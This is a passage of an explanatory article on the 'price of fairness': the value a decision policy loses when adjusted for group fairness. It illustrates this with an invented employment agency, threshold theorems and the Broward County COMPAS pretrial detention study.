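# The price of fairness in decision policies: how much value a fairness adjustment costs, and how to report it

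## What the price of fairness measures

The price of fairness is the value that a decision policy loses when an organisation adjusts it to treat groups of people more equally. A decision policy is a rule that turns predictions about people or cases into decisions, such as whether to select or reject them. Banks use such rules to choose borrowers, and employment agencies use them to choose who gets extra help. The New Zealand government has used predictions to identify newborns at high risk of maltreatment, so it could prioritise their families for preventive services.

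An organisation that cares only about total benefit picks the people with the highest predicted return. One group may then get far more places than another, or the policy may miss far more of the people in need in one group than in another. The organisation can narrow such a gap by replacing some of the people it picked with others further down its list. This usually reduces the total benefit somewhat, and that reduction is the price of fairness.

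### From a prediction to a decision

The sociological article *From fair predictions to just decisions* (2022) splits the allocation of a fixed number of units of some good among a larger number of candidates into a prediction step and a decision step. Suppose a bank has ten loans and a hundred applicants, and wants to lend to the ten most likely to repay. It can't know in advance who will repay, so in the prediction step it predicts repayment from things it can observe, such as each applicant's past repayments. In the decision step, the bank applies a rule to the predictions, for instance by ranking the applicants and lending to the top ten.

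The running example is an invented employment agency with 1,000 applicants for 200 places on a training course. Each place costs €400. Some applicants are in need, meaning that without help they would stay out of work for a long time. Training an applicant in need is worth €1,000 to the agency, and training anyone else is worth nothing. The agency cannot see who is in need, but it has a score for each applicant, which is an estimated probability of need. The applicants belong to two groups, A and B.

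| Probability of need | People in group A | People in group B | Expected value of giving one of them a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60 | 10 | €400 |
| 0.6 | 90 | 40 | €200 |
| 0.4 | 150 | 100 | €0 |
| 0.1 | 300 | 250 | −€300 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | |

The example assumes that the scores are calibrated within each group, which means that in each group, 60% of applicants with a score of 0.6 are in need. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, explain why calibration within groups matters. If a score of 0.6 meant a 70% chance of need in one group and 50% in the other, a decision-maker would have a clear incentive to treat people with identical scores differently. A calibrated score gives the rate of need among everyone who shares it, but it doesn't establish whether a particular applicant is in need.

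Calculating the last column of the table requires a value for each of the four combinations of decision and need. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, write these values as u₁₁ (selected for a place, in need), u₁₀ (selected, not in need), u₀₁ (rejected, in need) and u₀₀ (rejected, not in need). For the agency, u₁₁ is €1,000 − €400 = €600, u₁₀ is −€400, and both kinds of rejection count as zero. The expected value of a policy is the average of these values over everyone it covers, with each outcome weighted by its probability. The agency's figures below are totals for all 1,000 applicants, since totals are often easier to read than averages.

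With no limit on places, the best rule selects everyone whose probability of need exceeds a break-even point:

(u₀₀ − u₁₀) / (u₁₁ − u₁₀ + u₀₀ − u₀₁)

For the agency, the break-even probability is 400 / 1,000, or 0.4. A place for someone at probability p brings in €1,000 × p and costs €400, so it pays for itself only when p is above 0.4. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, use the same arithmetic for judges who must detain or release defendants before trial. They express the cost of detaining one person, c, in units of violent crime prevented, so detaining a defendant who has probability p of committing such a crime is worth p − c. The break-even point varies widely with the stakes. The textbook chapter *Classification* gives the example of a lender who loses six times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one. That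 lender should refuse anyone whose chance of repaying is below 6/7, about 86%.

All of this is value to the decision-maker. The people affected by the decisions have their own gains and losses, which Wilms and Heitz record in a separate set of four numbers. For example, a harsh medical treatment may help a patient who has the disease and harm one who does not, regardless of what the hospital gains. Corbett-Davies and colleagues call their measure "immediate" utility because it leaves out the long-run effects of the decisions.

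The last thing to define is capacity, the number or share of cases that an organisation can select. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) defines an allocation problem by a population, a value function and a capacity. The problem's value is the most that any policy can achieve within that capacity. One of the paper's cases, screening German jobseekers for risk of long-term unemployment, resembles the invented agency example. When the aim is to reach people in need, the best rule ranks everyone by probability of need and selects from the top until capacity is reached.

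The agency selects the 70 people at 0.8 and then the 130 at 0.6, which fills the 200 places exactly. Of these people, 150 are from group A and 50 are from group B. The expected number in need is 0.8 × 70 + 0.6 × 130 = 134, so the policy's expected value is 134 × €1,000 − 200 × €400 = €54,000.

More capacity would not help this agency, because the next people on the list are exactly at the break-even point. If the value function subtracts nothing for each place, extra places add value as long as they reach someone in need. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025), which also uses data on German jobseekers, the policy's value rose with screening capacity.

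### Recall, precision and three fairness metrics

Five rates describe how a policy treats a group. The base rate is the share of the group that has the outcome in question, which here is need. The selection rate is the share of the group that the policy selects. Recall is the share of those in need whom the policy selects, and precision is the share of those selected who are in need. The false positive rate is the share of those *not* in need whom the policy selects. The rates for the agency's policy are as follows.

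| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number in need | 192 | 97 | 289 |
| Base rate | 32.0% | 24.3% | 28.9% |
| People selected | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| In need and selected | 102 | 32 | 134 |
| Selection rate | 25.0% | 12.5% | 20.0% |
| Recall | 53.1% | 33.0% | 46.4% |
| Precision | 68.0% | 64.0% | 67.0% |
| False positive rate | 11.8% | 5.9% | 9.3% |

The agency applied the same cut-off to everyone and did not use group membership. Even so, members of group A are twice as likely as members of group B to get a place. Among people in need, the chance is better than even in group A and one in three in group B. These gaps arise because scores are distributed differently in the two groups. More than half of the people in need in group A score 0.6 or higher, while two thirds of those in group B score 0.4 or 0.1, as do a larger number of group B members who don't need help.

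Whether this is unfair, and by how much, depends on the metric. Three metrics matter most for what follows.

Equal selection rates, often called statistical or demographic parity, means that the policy selects the same share of each group. The usual argument for it is that all groups have an equal claim to the good the policy allocates. But *Classification* points out that a company could meet this requirement while hiring carefully from one group and carelessly from another, which would set up the second group to look worse later.

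Equal recall requires that people in need have the same chance of selection whichever group they belong to. Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced it in 2016 under the name equal opportunity. The third metric, equal false positive rates or predictive equality, requires that the policy select people without the outcome equally often in each group. Which of these two error rates matters more depends on what selection does to a person. For a defendant, selection means jail, so the concern is that the court will detain people who would not have committed a violent crime. A place on a training course does little harm to someone who doesn't need it. The agency's serious mistake is turning away people in need, so recall is the more natural metric for it.

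A group's selection rate equals its recall times its base rate, plus its false positive rate times the share of the group without the outcome. Two groups with the same recall and false positive rate will therefore have different selection rates unless their base rates are equal or the policy selects people with the outcome at the same rate as people without it. *Classification* gives a short proof of this.

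Calibration can also conflict with equal average scores across groups. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score calibrated within each group can have equal averages across groups, both for people in need and for people not in need, only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. The agency's groups have different base rates, and its predictions are imperfect. Its scores are calibrated, but the average score among people in need is 0.51 in group A and 0.41 in group B.

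An organisation therefore has to choose a fairness metric, and each price of fairness is specific to one fairness requirement. The fairness gap is the difference between the groups on the chosen metric. For the agency, it is 12.5 percentage points on selection rates and 20.1 on recall. An organisation can also decide to close only part of the gap. Plotting the highest attainable value against the size of the remaining gap gives the value-fairness frontier, the set of policies whose value cannot rise without widening the gap. Wilms and Heitz study this frontier without assuming a particular way of building the policy, so that it can be used to compare technical methods.

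### The definition and where it came from

To state the price, an organisation needs a baseline policy, which is usually the one with the highest expected value when there is no fairness requirement. Its value is the "best value". The "fair value" is the value of the policy after the adjustment. As an amount,

price of fairness = best value − fair value

and as a share,

price of fairness = (best value − fair value) / best value

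The agency's best value is €54,000. It always fills all 200 places, so the cost of places stays at €80,000 and any loss comes from reaching fewer people in need. Each fewer person in need reached lowers the value by €1,000, which is 1.9% of the best value but 0.7% of the €134,000 gross benefit, so the choice of denominator matters. Each change to the selection is a swap, in which one selected person is replaced by another. Swapping a person with a 0.6 probability of being in need for one with a 0.4 probability costs €200 in expectation.

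When the baseline is the best available policy, the price of fairness cannot be negative. The fair policy was already one of the options, and a fairness requirement can only remove options.

The idea of a price of fairness comes from operations research, and from a question about air traffic. In bad weather, the US Federal Aviation Administration has to reallocate take-off and landing slots among airlines. Researchers had developed methods for doing this at the lowest total cost of delay, and in *The Price of Fairness* (2011), Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis asked why the resulting schedules went unused. Such a schedule can put much of the delay on one airline. In a follow-up paper, *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* (2012), they called it somewhat surprising that US practice did not take delays into account when reallocating slots. The emphasis was on an allocation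 that the airlines could regard as fair.

If fairness decides whether anyone will adopt a schedule, planners need to know how much total benefit a fair schedule gives up. "The Price of Fairness" measures total benefit as the sum of all parties' utilities. It compares the largest possible sum with the sum under a fair allocation, such as the max-min allocation, which makes the worst-off party as well off as it can be. The price of fairness is the relative loss between the two, and the paper also derives bounds on how large that loss can be. In another of its examples, a rule for allocating donor kidneys that adds the most years of life overall may do badly by patients of a certain age.

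Studies of decision policies consider groups of applicants instead of airlines, and use a metric such as equal recall instead of the max-min rule. They use the same fraction, but "price of fairness" does not always refer to it. In the mathematics of fair division, the term often means the best value divided by the fair value, so 1 means no loss and 1.25 means a loss of 20%.

A bigger difference is whether the number describes the worst possible case or an agency's actual case. Jabbari and Wang's *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) defines the price as the largest value of 1 − (fair value / best value) over all possible instances of a selection problem, meaning every population and every set of payoffs that its model allows. A price near 1 means that in at least one of those instances, the fair policy loses almost all of the best value. To find how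 much value its own adjustment loses, an agency has to work from its own applicants, places and values, and the result may be far below the worst case.

### Why lost accuracy is not lost value

Much of the research that seems to report a price of fairness instead reports lost accuracy, where accuracy is the share of all cases that a policy or model gets right. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a paper on property tax assessments, describes the usual set-up in fair machine learning as maximising accuracy subject to a fairness constraint. Accuracy is also a common measure outside fairness research. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common way to evaluate yes-or-no predictions at two of them, the machine learning conference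 ICML and the fairness conference FAccT.

Flores and colleagues show that ranking policies by accuracy amounts to assuming that a false positive and a false negative are equally harmful, so accuracy equals value only in that special case. In criminal sentencing, this would mean treating wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally harmful. When the outcome is rare, a useless model can also be highly accurate. For example, a model that predicts "no fatal accident" for every driver is nearly always right, but it can't help assess risk.

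Accuracy can be a poor measure of a policy's value, as the agency's numbers show. Its policy gets 779 of 1,000 cases right, or 77.9%, by selecting 134 people in need and turning away 645 who are not. If the agency closed the course and rejected everybody, it would still be right about the 711 people not in need, for an accuracy of 71.1%. The programme is worth €54,000, but its accuracy is less than seven points higher than that of having no programme.

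A fall in accuracy can also be mistaken for a loss of value. Suppose the agency had 450 places and gave the extra 250 to the people at 0.4. It would reach another 100 people in need, which would be worth €100,000, but the extra places would also cost €100,000. Expected value would stay at €54,000, while accuracy would fall by five points to 72.9%.

Fixed capacity removes part of the problem. If an agency has 200 places to fill, each additional person in need whom it misses means one more place goes to someone who did not need it, so recall, precision, accuracy and value all fall together. Flores and colleagues prove that, for a known number of selections, precision and recall rank models in the same order as net benefit, a standard measure of value. A study that reports lost precision at fixed capacity therefore at least ranks its policies correctly.

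The size of the loss still depends on how much reaching a person in need is worth. At the agency, one point of accuracy corresponds to five people in need, or €5,000, which is 9% of the best value. If reaching a person in need were worth €700, the agency would select the same 200 people, but the best value would be only €13,800. One point of accuracy would then cost €3,500, a quarter of the best value.

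Published accuracy losses can't be read directly as the price of fairness. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) compares models before and after a fairness adjustment. In one of its evaluations, three types of model each cut the gap in selection rates by 96 to 97%. Gradient boosting lost 0.159 in accuracy, logistic regression lost 0.148 and a random forest lost only 0.010. The random forest result is a good reason to doubt that a large gain in fairness always requires a large loss in accuracy. But the paper also notes that its accuracy losses include the effect of a change in the objective behind the decisions, so the fairness requirement may not account for all of the 0.159. Converting the part due to fairness into a price would also require knowing how much value each kind of error loses.

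## How a fairness requirement changes the best policy

The employment agency's best policy selects 25% of group A and 12.5% of group B. To close that gap, or the gap in recall, the agency has to give some of its 200 places to different people. Many different selections would meet either requirement, but some lose far more value than others, so the first step is to find the one that loses the least.

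### The threshold theorem

Corbett-Davies and colleagues worked this out in their 2017 paper on pretrial detention. They write d(X) for the decision about a person with observed characteristics X, where 1 means select, 0 means reject and anything in between means a lottery. Selecting someone with probability p of having the outcome is worth p − c, where c is the cost of selecting one person as a fraction of the benefit of selecting someone who has the outcome. The utility of a policy is then

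E[d(X)(p − c)]

where E stands for the average over everyone the policy covers. For the agency, c is its break-even probability, 0.4.

With no fairness requirement, the theorem gives the break-even rule, which selects everyone whose p is at least c, whatever their group. If selection rates must be equal, the best policy has a separate threshold for each group. Requiring equal false positive rates also leads to separate thresholds, but at different levels. For example, a court might detain black defendants whose risk is at least 0.2 and white defendants whose risk is at least 0.1.

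The unconstrained case follows directly from the formula, because each person's contribution, d(X)(p − c), depends neither on anyone else nor on group membership.

Suppose the fairness requirement is equal selection rates, and the common rate is 20%. The best policy then selects the 20% of each group with the highest p. Because the groups have different distributions of p, the cutoff usually differs between them.

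Equal false positive rates need a more careful argument, because a policy could meet that requirement by selecting people who almost certainly lack the outcome in the group with the lower rate. Suppose the agency did this in group B, selecting 10 people with a 0.1 probability of being in need while turning away people at 0.4. Dropping those 10 removes 9 expected false positives. Each person at 0.4 adds only 0.6, so the agency can select 15 of them instead and keep the same expected false positive rate. It then selects five more people in total, and the expected number of people in need among those selected also rises by five. Any policy that passes over higher-probability members of a group in favour of lower-probability ones can be improved in this way, so the best policy uses a probability threshold within each group.

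In this argument, the number of people selected can change, but the agency has exactly 200 places. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also proved that the result holds when the number is fixed. Raising c reduces the number of people selected, so for any number of places, there is a value of c at which the best policy fills them exactly.

The theorem assumes that p varies smoothly, with no two people tied. Applicants to the agency have only four possible scores, so the agency sometimes needs a lottery to choose among people at the threshold.

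Group-specific thresholds reduce value whenever they differ from the single best threshold. They could match it by chance, but Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that for almost every set of group risk distributions, no utility-maximising policy has equal selection rates or equal false positive rates. This conflict can arise even when base rates are equal. In a simulation from the 2017 paper, two populations have the same average risk, but one has more people at very high risk. A single threshold selects more of that group and produces more false positives in it.

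"One threshold for all" refers to the probability p, which a raw score can estimate poorly. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use, is calculated without using gender. In data from Broward County, Florida, about 55% of women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended, compared with about 65% of men with the same score. A court that detained everyone with a score of seven or more would therefore detain women at a lower risk of reoffending than men. Using different score cut-offs for women and men would bring the court closer to a single threshold on risk.

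### The agency under each requirement

To equalise selection rates while filling 200 places, the agency must select 20% of each group, which is 120 people from group A and 80 from group B. It had selected 150 and 50, so 30 places must move from group A to group B. Taking them from people at 0.6 loses the least value. In group B, everyone at 0.6 or above already has a place, so the next people to select are at 0.4.

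Of the 30 people in group A who lose a place, 18 are expected to be in need. Of the 30 people in group B who gain one, 12 are. The agency now reaches 128 people in need instead of 134. In general, when capacity is fixed,

price of fairness = number of swaps × average fall in p per swap × value of reaching one person

Here that is 30 × 0.2 × €1,000 = €6,000, or 11.1% of the best value.

The best policy under equal recall also uses a threshold in each group, as a direct argument shows, although the 2017 theorem does not cover this case. If recall is the same in both groups, the number of people reached is that common recall times the 289 people in need. The agency therefore wants the highest common recall that 200 places can provide, which it gets by selecting from the top of each group. After m swaps, recall is (102 − 0.6m) / 192 in group A and (32 + 0.4m) / 97 in group B. These are equal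 when m is about 27.8, where recall is 44.4% in both groups and the loss is 27.8 × 0.2, or about 5.6 people. Only whole people can be swapped, and 28 swaps bring the two recall rates within 0.2 percentage points of each other.

The same method gives the result for equal false positive rates. Fractions of a swap in the table can be read as lotteries.

| | Swaps | People in need reached | Price of fairness | Share of best value | Recall, A and B |
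|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 0 | 134.0 | €0 | 0% | 53.1%, 33.0% |
| Equal false positive rates | 19.7 | 130.1 | €3,934 | 7.3% | 47.0%, 41.1% |
| Equal recall | 27.8 | 128.4 | €5,556 | 10.3% | 44.4%, 44.4% |
| Equal selection rates | 30.0 | 128.0 | €6,000 | 11.1% | 43.8%, 45.4% |

All three requirements move places to group B, so meeting one of them also narrows the other gaps. Equalizing selection rates moves slightly more places than equal recall requires, so group B ends up with the higher recall.

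Meeting two fairness requirements at once loses much more value than meeting one. Equalised odds requires both equal recall and equal false positive rates. The agency sets a threshold for each group, but because it must fill exactly 200 places, choosing one threshold determines the other. A single fairness requirement then fixes both. One requirement needs 19.7 swaps and the other needs 27.8, so no pair of thresholds meets both. To satisfy equalised odds, the agency has to stop using thresholds in group A and give some places there to people with lower scores than others it rejects. Its predictions separate people in need from the rest less well in group B, and equalised odds in effect makes it predict just as badly in group A. It can then reach at most about 124 people in need, a loss of 10 people and 18.6% of the best value.

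### The price of one more point

The agency may want to close only part of a gap. Each swap lowers the selection rate in group A by 1/600 and raises it in group B by 1/400, which narrows the gap by 0.42 percentage points. A swap costs €200, so narrowing the gap by one percentage point costs €480. Each swap narrows the recall gap by 0.72 points, at a cost of about €276 per point.

In optimisation, this figure is the constraint's multiplier, the change in the best attainable value when the constraint tightens or loosens by one unit. Unlike the total price, it lets a decision-maker judge whether the next point of fairness is worth the value lost.

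Group-specific thresholds also follow from the multiplier. At €480 per point, selecting one more person from group A widens the gap by a sixth of a point, a charge of €80, while selecting one more from group B narrows it by a quarter of a point, a credit of €120. The charge reduces the value to the agency of selecting someone in group A at 0.6 from €200 to €120, and the credit raises the value of selecting someone in group B at 0.4 from zero to €120. A single cutoff of €120 in adjusted value therefore gives a threshold of 0.6 in group A and 0.4 in group B.

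In the example, each point of the gap closed loses the same amount of value, because every swap replaces someone who scores 0.6 with someone who scores 0.4. With finer scores, the first swaps would lose almost no value, since they would exchange people just above the common threshold for people just below it. Later swaps would involve people further from the threshold on both sides, so the multiplier would rise as the gap closed.

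### Ways to impose the requirement

An organisation can impose a fairness requirement at several stages between collecting data and making decisions.

The agency's swaps are an example of adjusting outputs, also called post-processing. The organisation keeps its prediction model but changes the rule that turns predictions into decisions, for instance by setting a different threshold for each group. If the predicted probabilities are accurate, this method meets the requirements above with the smallest possible loss. However, the organisation has to know each person's group and use it openly. Corbett-Davies and colleagues expected race-specific thresholds for detention to trigger strict scrutiny, the most demanding form of review that US courts apply to government decisions.

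Pre-processing changes the training data before a model is built. Feldman and colleagues proposed replacing each person's attributes with their rank within their own group, so that a defendant riskier than 90% of black defendants looks the same as one riskier than 90% of white defendants. A single threshold then selects both groups at equal rates. According to the 2017 paper, this method is optimal only when it converts the final risk scores to ranks. Converting the model's input attributes instead loses extra value.

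Other methods change the training so that the model learns to be both accurate and fair. Some set a limit on the gap and look for the most accurate model within it. Others produce a range of models. For example, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, repeatedly relabeled and reweighted the data to fit models ranging from the most accurate one to one with almost equal selection rates.

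A penalty weight puts fairness into the objective, either in training or when choosing thresholds. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, minimise

(1 − λ) × loss + λ × unfairness

where λ runs from 0, which ignores fairness, to 1, which considers nothing else. Solving the problem for many values of λ traces out policies on the value-fairness frontier. The ratio λ / (1 − λ) plays the part of the multiplier, as it states how much loss the organisation will accept to reduce unfairness by one unit.

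The weight λ is hard to interpret without the units of loss and unfairness. If the agency measured loss in euros and unfairness in percentage points of selection rate, the tipping point of €480 per point would be a λ of 0.998. The agency would make no swaps below that weight and all 30 above it. No weight would single out a policy that closes half the gap, because the agency's frontier is a straight line. The agency can choose such a policy directly by setting a limit on the gap.

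The loss reported in a published result includes both the loss that the fairness requirement makes unavoidable and any extra loss caused by the method, which varies widely between methods. The two can be separated only by comparing the method's policy with the best policy that meets the same requirement.

Some measures narrow gaps without a fairness requirement. Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention collecting more data to improve predictions and raising the threshold for detention so that courts wrongly detain fewer people of every race. Courts could also replace jail with community supervision, which would make each mistake less harmful.

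### The Broward County test

The 2017 paper also estimated the size of the loss on real cases. It used records that the news organisation ProPublica had collected on people whom COMPAS scored in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. The researchers kept black and white defendants who were scored within 30 days of arrest, and left out ordinary traffic crimes. Defendants also had to have either been arrested for a violent crime within two years or spent at least two years outside a correctional facility without such an arrest. That left 3,377 defendants.

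They counted a new arrest for a violent crime within two years as the outcome that detention would have prevented. They replaced COMPAS scores with their own model, trained on all the available features except race. It ranked defendants slightly better than COMPAS did, and adding race did not improve it.

Every policy in the test detained 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS rated medium or high risk. The researchers split the data at random 100 times. Each time, they fitted the model and chose the thresholds on 70% of the defendants, then measured the results on the other 30%. They averaged the results over all the splits.

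With a single threshold, the policy detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants. The researchers then imposed three requirements in turn: equal detention rates, equal false positive rates, and conditional statistical parity. The last requires equal detention rates only among defendants who are alike on factors the policymaker considers legitimate. For this factor, the researchers used the number of prior convictions, grouped into four bands.

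| Requirement | Share of detainees who were low risk | Estimated rise in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal selection rates given prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

"Low risk" here means that the single-threshold policy would have released the person, so the middle column shows the share of detainees who took the place of someone riskier. Under equal selection rates, that share was 17%. Because 30% of defendants were detained, this amounts to about five in every 100 defendants. The third requirement reduced value the least, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on which factors count as legitimate. If every factor did, the policy would not have to change.

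The last column gives the rise in violent crime committed by released defendants, compared with the single-threshold policy, not a share of the best value. The percentage depends heavily on which measure is used. For the agency, equal selection rates mean missing six more people in need, which raises the number missed by 3.9%, lowers the number reached by 4.5% and lowers value by 11.1%. The 9% from Broward County is an increase in bad outcomes, like the agency's 3.9%, and the paper's table doesn't include enough information to convert it to a fall in value.

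### Re-arrest data and the cost of detention

The estimates depend on treating a new arrest as a new crime. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that if police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, black defendants may be arrested more often than white defendants who commit the same offence. The data would then understate the risk that white defendants pose.

Inflated risk figures can make the price of fairness look higher than it is. Suppose a court must equalize selection rates, so it releases a black defendant with a measured risk of 0.30 and detains a white defendant with a measured risk of 0.20. The swap appears to add 0.10 expected violent crimes. If heavier policing had inflated the black defendant's figure by a quarter, the true risk would be 0.24 and the swap would add only 0.04. If it had inflated the figure by more than half, the swap would improve public safety.

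How far this applies to Broward County depends on whether arrests for violent crime are biased in this way. The 2017 paper argues that serious crimes are less open to biased recording than minor ones, citing research by Skeem and Lowenkamp, who found that the racial make-up of people arrested for violent offences matches victims' reports and people's accounts of their own offending. The 2023 paper adds a study in which white offenders were somewhat more likely than black offenders to be arrested for robbery and assault, but concedes that drug arrests are biased against black and Hispanic people. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) also notes the rough match between victim reports and arrests, but says more evidence is needed on whether re-arrest reliably measures reoffending.

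Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that bias in arrests is not limited to drug offences, pointing out that black people make up a larger share of arrests for violent crime than of convictions. On their view, a fairness requirement can correct a distorted prediction, so predicting arrests less accurately need not make society worse off.

The paper's argument about arrest data is serious, but its experiment doesn't show that fairness was achieved without any loss. Moving from the most accurate model to the one with almost equal selection rates reduced the number of reoffenders wrongly rated low risk from 90 to 3, but raised the number of people wrongly rated high risk from 231 to 421. The fairer model therefore rated 277 more people as high risk. A court can always miss fewer reoffenders by detaining more people, with or without a fairness requirement. The Broward County test ruled out this effect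 by holding the number of detainees fixed.

The dataset also overstates recidivism rates because ProPublica applied a two-year cut-off only to people who did not reoffend, as *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found. The 2017 paper's rule for choosing defendants seems to have the same asymmetry, which probably inflates its risk estimates, though the effect on the 9%, 7% and 4% figures is unclear. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey, repeats advice against using the COMPAS data to demonstrate new fairness methods, because results taken out of context could mislead the debate on criminal justice.

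The 30% limit is itself a judgement about the cost of detention, c, even though every policy under it detains the same number of people. Detaining 30% is optimal only if c equals the risk of the last person detained. A court that considered jail more harmful would detain fewer people and face a different price of fairness.

The test also assumes that detention does the same harm whoever is detained. The 2017 paper gives the counterexample of a defendant who is her children's only carer. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in an earlier paper also called *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, add that detaining black defendants might, hypothetically, do more social harm than detaining white defendants. In that case, the best policy would have group-specific thresholds even without a fairness requirement, and part of the measured loss would disappear.

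### The later position

In 2017, Corbett-Davies and colleagues described a conflict between two legitimate aims and said the best choice was unclear. In 2018, Corbett-Davies and Goel argued that it is often preferable to treat people with similar risks similarly, even if error rates then differ between groups. The 2023 paper goes further, arguing that requirements such as equal selection rates can harm the people they are meant to protect.

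Corbett-Davies and colleagues give the example of diabetes screening, where tests are not scarce. If screening is worthwhile for anyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, then 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of White Americans should be screened. Equalising the rates at 75% would require raising the threshold to about 2.2% for Asian Americans and lowering it to about 1% for White Americans. Some Asian patients would then miss a test they should have, and some White patients would have one they don't need. Corbett-Davies and colleagues see no compensating benefit. The agency's case is different because its places are scarce, and every place taken from one group goes to someone in the other.

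In their second example, places are scarce. A hospital programme for patients with complex needs can enrol about 1,000 of roughly 50,000 patients. If it chooses the patients most likely to have high medical costs, 758 of those enrolled turn out to have high costs and 205 are Black. Requiring equal recall reduces these numbers to 747 and 113. The price of fairness is only 11 high-cost patients, or 1.5%, but the requirement removes almost half of the Black patients. Black patients in the data were more likely to have high costs, so their recall was already higher, and equalising it meant raising the threshold for them. Among women aged 25 to 34, the pattern was reversed, and equal recall enrolled more Black patients.

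These researchers accept group-specific thresholds but object to letting a parity formula set them. In a model of college admissions where the college values both academic preparation and diversity, they proved that every policy on the frontier between the two aims uses a threshold for each group. They would have the decision-maker draw the frontier, for example between high-cost patients and Black patients enrolled, and choose a point on it. A policy with equal selection rates or equal false positive rates may happen to fall on such a frontier. A policy that satisfies equalised odds almost never does, because equalised odds imposes more conditions than there are thresholds to adjust, which is also why it lost the agency so much value.

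## What makes the loss large or small

Equalising selection rates costs the employment agency €6,000, because it takes 30 swaps at €200 each. With finer scores, the first swaps would cost much less, and a short formula gives the approximate total.

### Small moves of places

Suppose the agency's scores were continuous and it filled its places using a single threshold, t. It then moves places equal to a share δ of all applicants from group A to group B. The loss depends on how many people have scores near t. Let f_A and f_B be the densities of groups A and B at t, measured as a share of all applicants per unit of score. If f_A is 0.5, the members of group A in a band of scores 0.1 wide around t make up 5% of all applicants.

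To give up its places, group A needs a higher threshold, t + δ/f_A. The people who lose a place have scores between the old threshold and the new one, so they average t + δ/(2f_A). Group B's threshold falls to t − δ/f_B, and the people who gain a place average t − δ/(2f_B). The average fall in probability per swap is the difference between the two averages:

½δ(1/f_A + 1/f_B)

Multiplying this by δ, the number of swaps per applicant, gives the loss per applicant:

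loss ≈ ½δ²(1/f_A + 1/f_B)

The loss is counted in people in need, each worth €1,000 to the agency.

Moving 30 places among 1,000 applicants gives δ = 0.03. If f_A is 0.5 and f_B is 0.3, group A's threshold rises by 0.06 and group B's falls by 0.10. The average swap loses 0.08, and the last few lose about 0.16 each. The total loss is 0.03 × 0.08 = 0.0024 per applicant. With 1,000 applicants, that is 2.4 people in need, or €2,400, compared with €6,000 when there are only four scores. Moving half as many places would lose 0.0006 per applicant, a quarter as much.

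For equal selection rates, δ is the gap between the groups' rates multiplied by both groups' shares of the population. The agency's gap of 12.5 points gives 0.125 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.03. Doubling the gap doubles δ and roughly quadruples the loss. The loss is also smaller when many people in both groups have scores near the threshold, because the agency can find replacements without going far down its list.

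The approximation fails when scores are clustered with gaps between them. With nobody between 0.4 and 0.6, the agency's first swap loses 0.2, and half the move loses half as much as the full move instead of a quarter. Clustering can also make swaps lose nothing, if people in both groups are tied at the threshold. The approximation is also less accurate for large moves, because it treats f_A and f_B as constant over the range that the thresholds cross. If scores become sparser away from the starting point, it underestimates the loss.

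The formula also assumes an optimal baseline, in which both groups start from the same threshold on true probability. If they start from different thresholds, t_A and t_B, the loss has an extra term, δ(t_A − t_B). If group A has the lower threshold, this term is negative and the first swaps raise value.

A similar square law holds for a requirement that does not involve groups. *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies individual fairness, which requires people with similar characteristics to have similar chances of selection. A contextual bandit is a repeated choice between actions in which the decision-maker sees a person's characteristics before choosing and afterwards learns only the result of the chosen action. The paper's fairness rule sets a limit, L, on how quickly the chance of selection can change from one person to a slightly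 different one. A higher L is more permissive.

With no fairness rule, the best policy jumps from never selecting to always selecting at the boundary where both actions are equally good. Under the rule, the chance of selection must rise gradually. Xue and colleagues prove that the best fair policy uses lotteries only within a distance 1/L of the boundary. The share of people in that band and the most that a wrong decision there can lose are both roughly proportional to 1/L. The total loss is therefore proportional to 1/L² once L is large enough.

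For example, suppose people differ in one characteristic, x, spread evenly from 0 to 1, and selecting someone is worth x − 0.5. The best fair policy loses 1/(24L²) per person, so raising L from 5 to 10 cuts the loss from 0.0017 to 0.0004. The theorem assumes that people are spread over the whole range of characteristics, much as the group formula assumes that there are people near the threshold. At L = 0, everyone must have the same chance of selection, and the square law no longer applies.

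### Capacity and group size

The square law describes small moves at one capacity. Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-Constrained Fairness*, ask how the loss changes as capacity changes. They hold the number of selected people fixed when they compare a fair policy with the best one, because part of the cost in earlier studies may have come from selecting more or fewer people. As with the agency's swaps,

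cost = share of cases swapped × average cost per swap

The agency swaps 3% of its applicants. Each swap reaches 0.2 fewer people in need on average, and people in need make up 28.9% of applicants, so recall falls by 0.03 × 0.2 / 0.289, or 2.1 percentage points.

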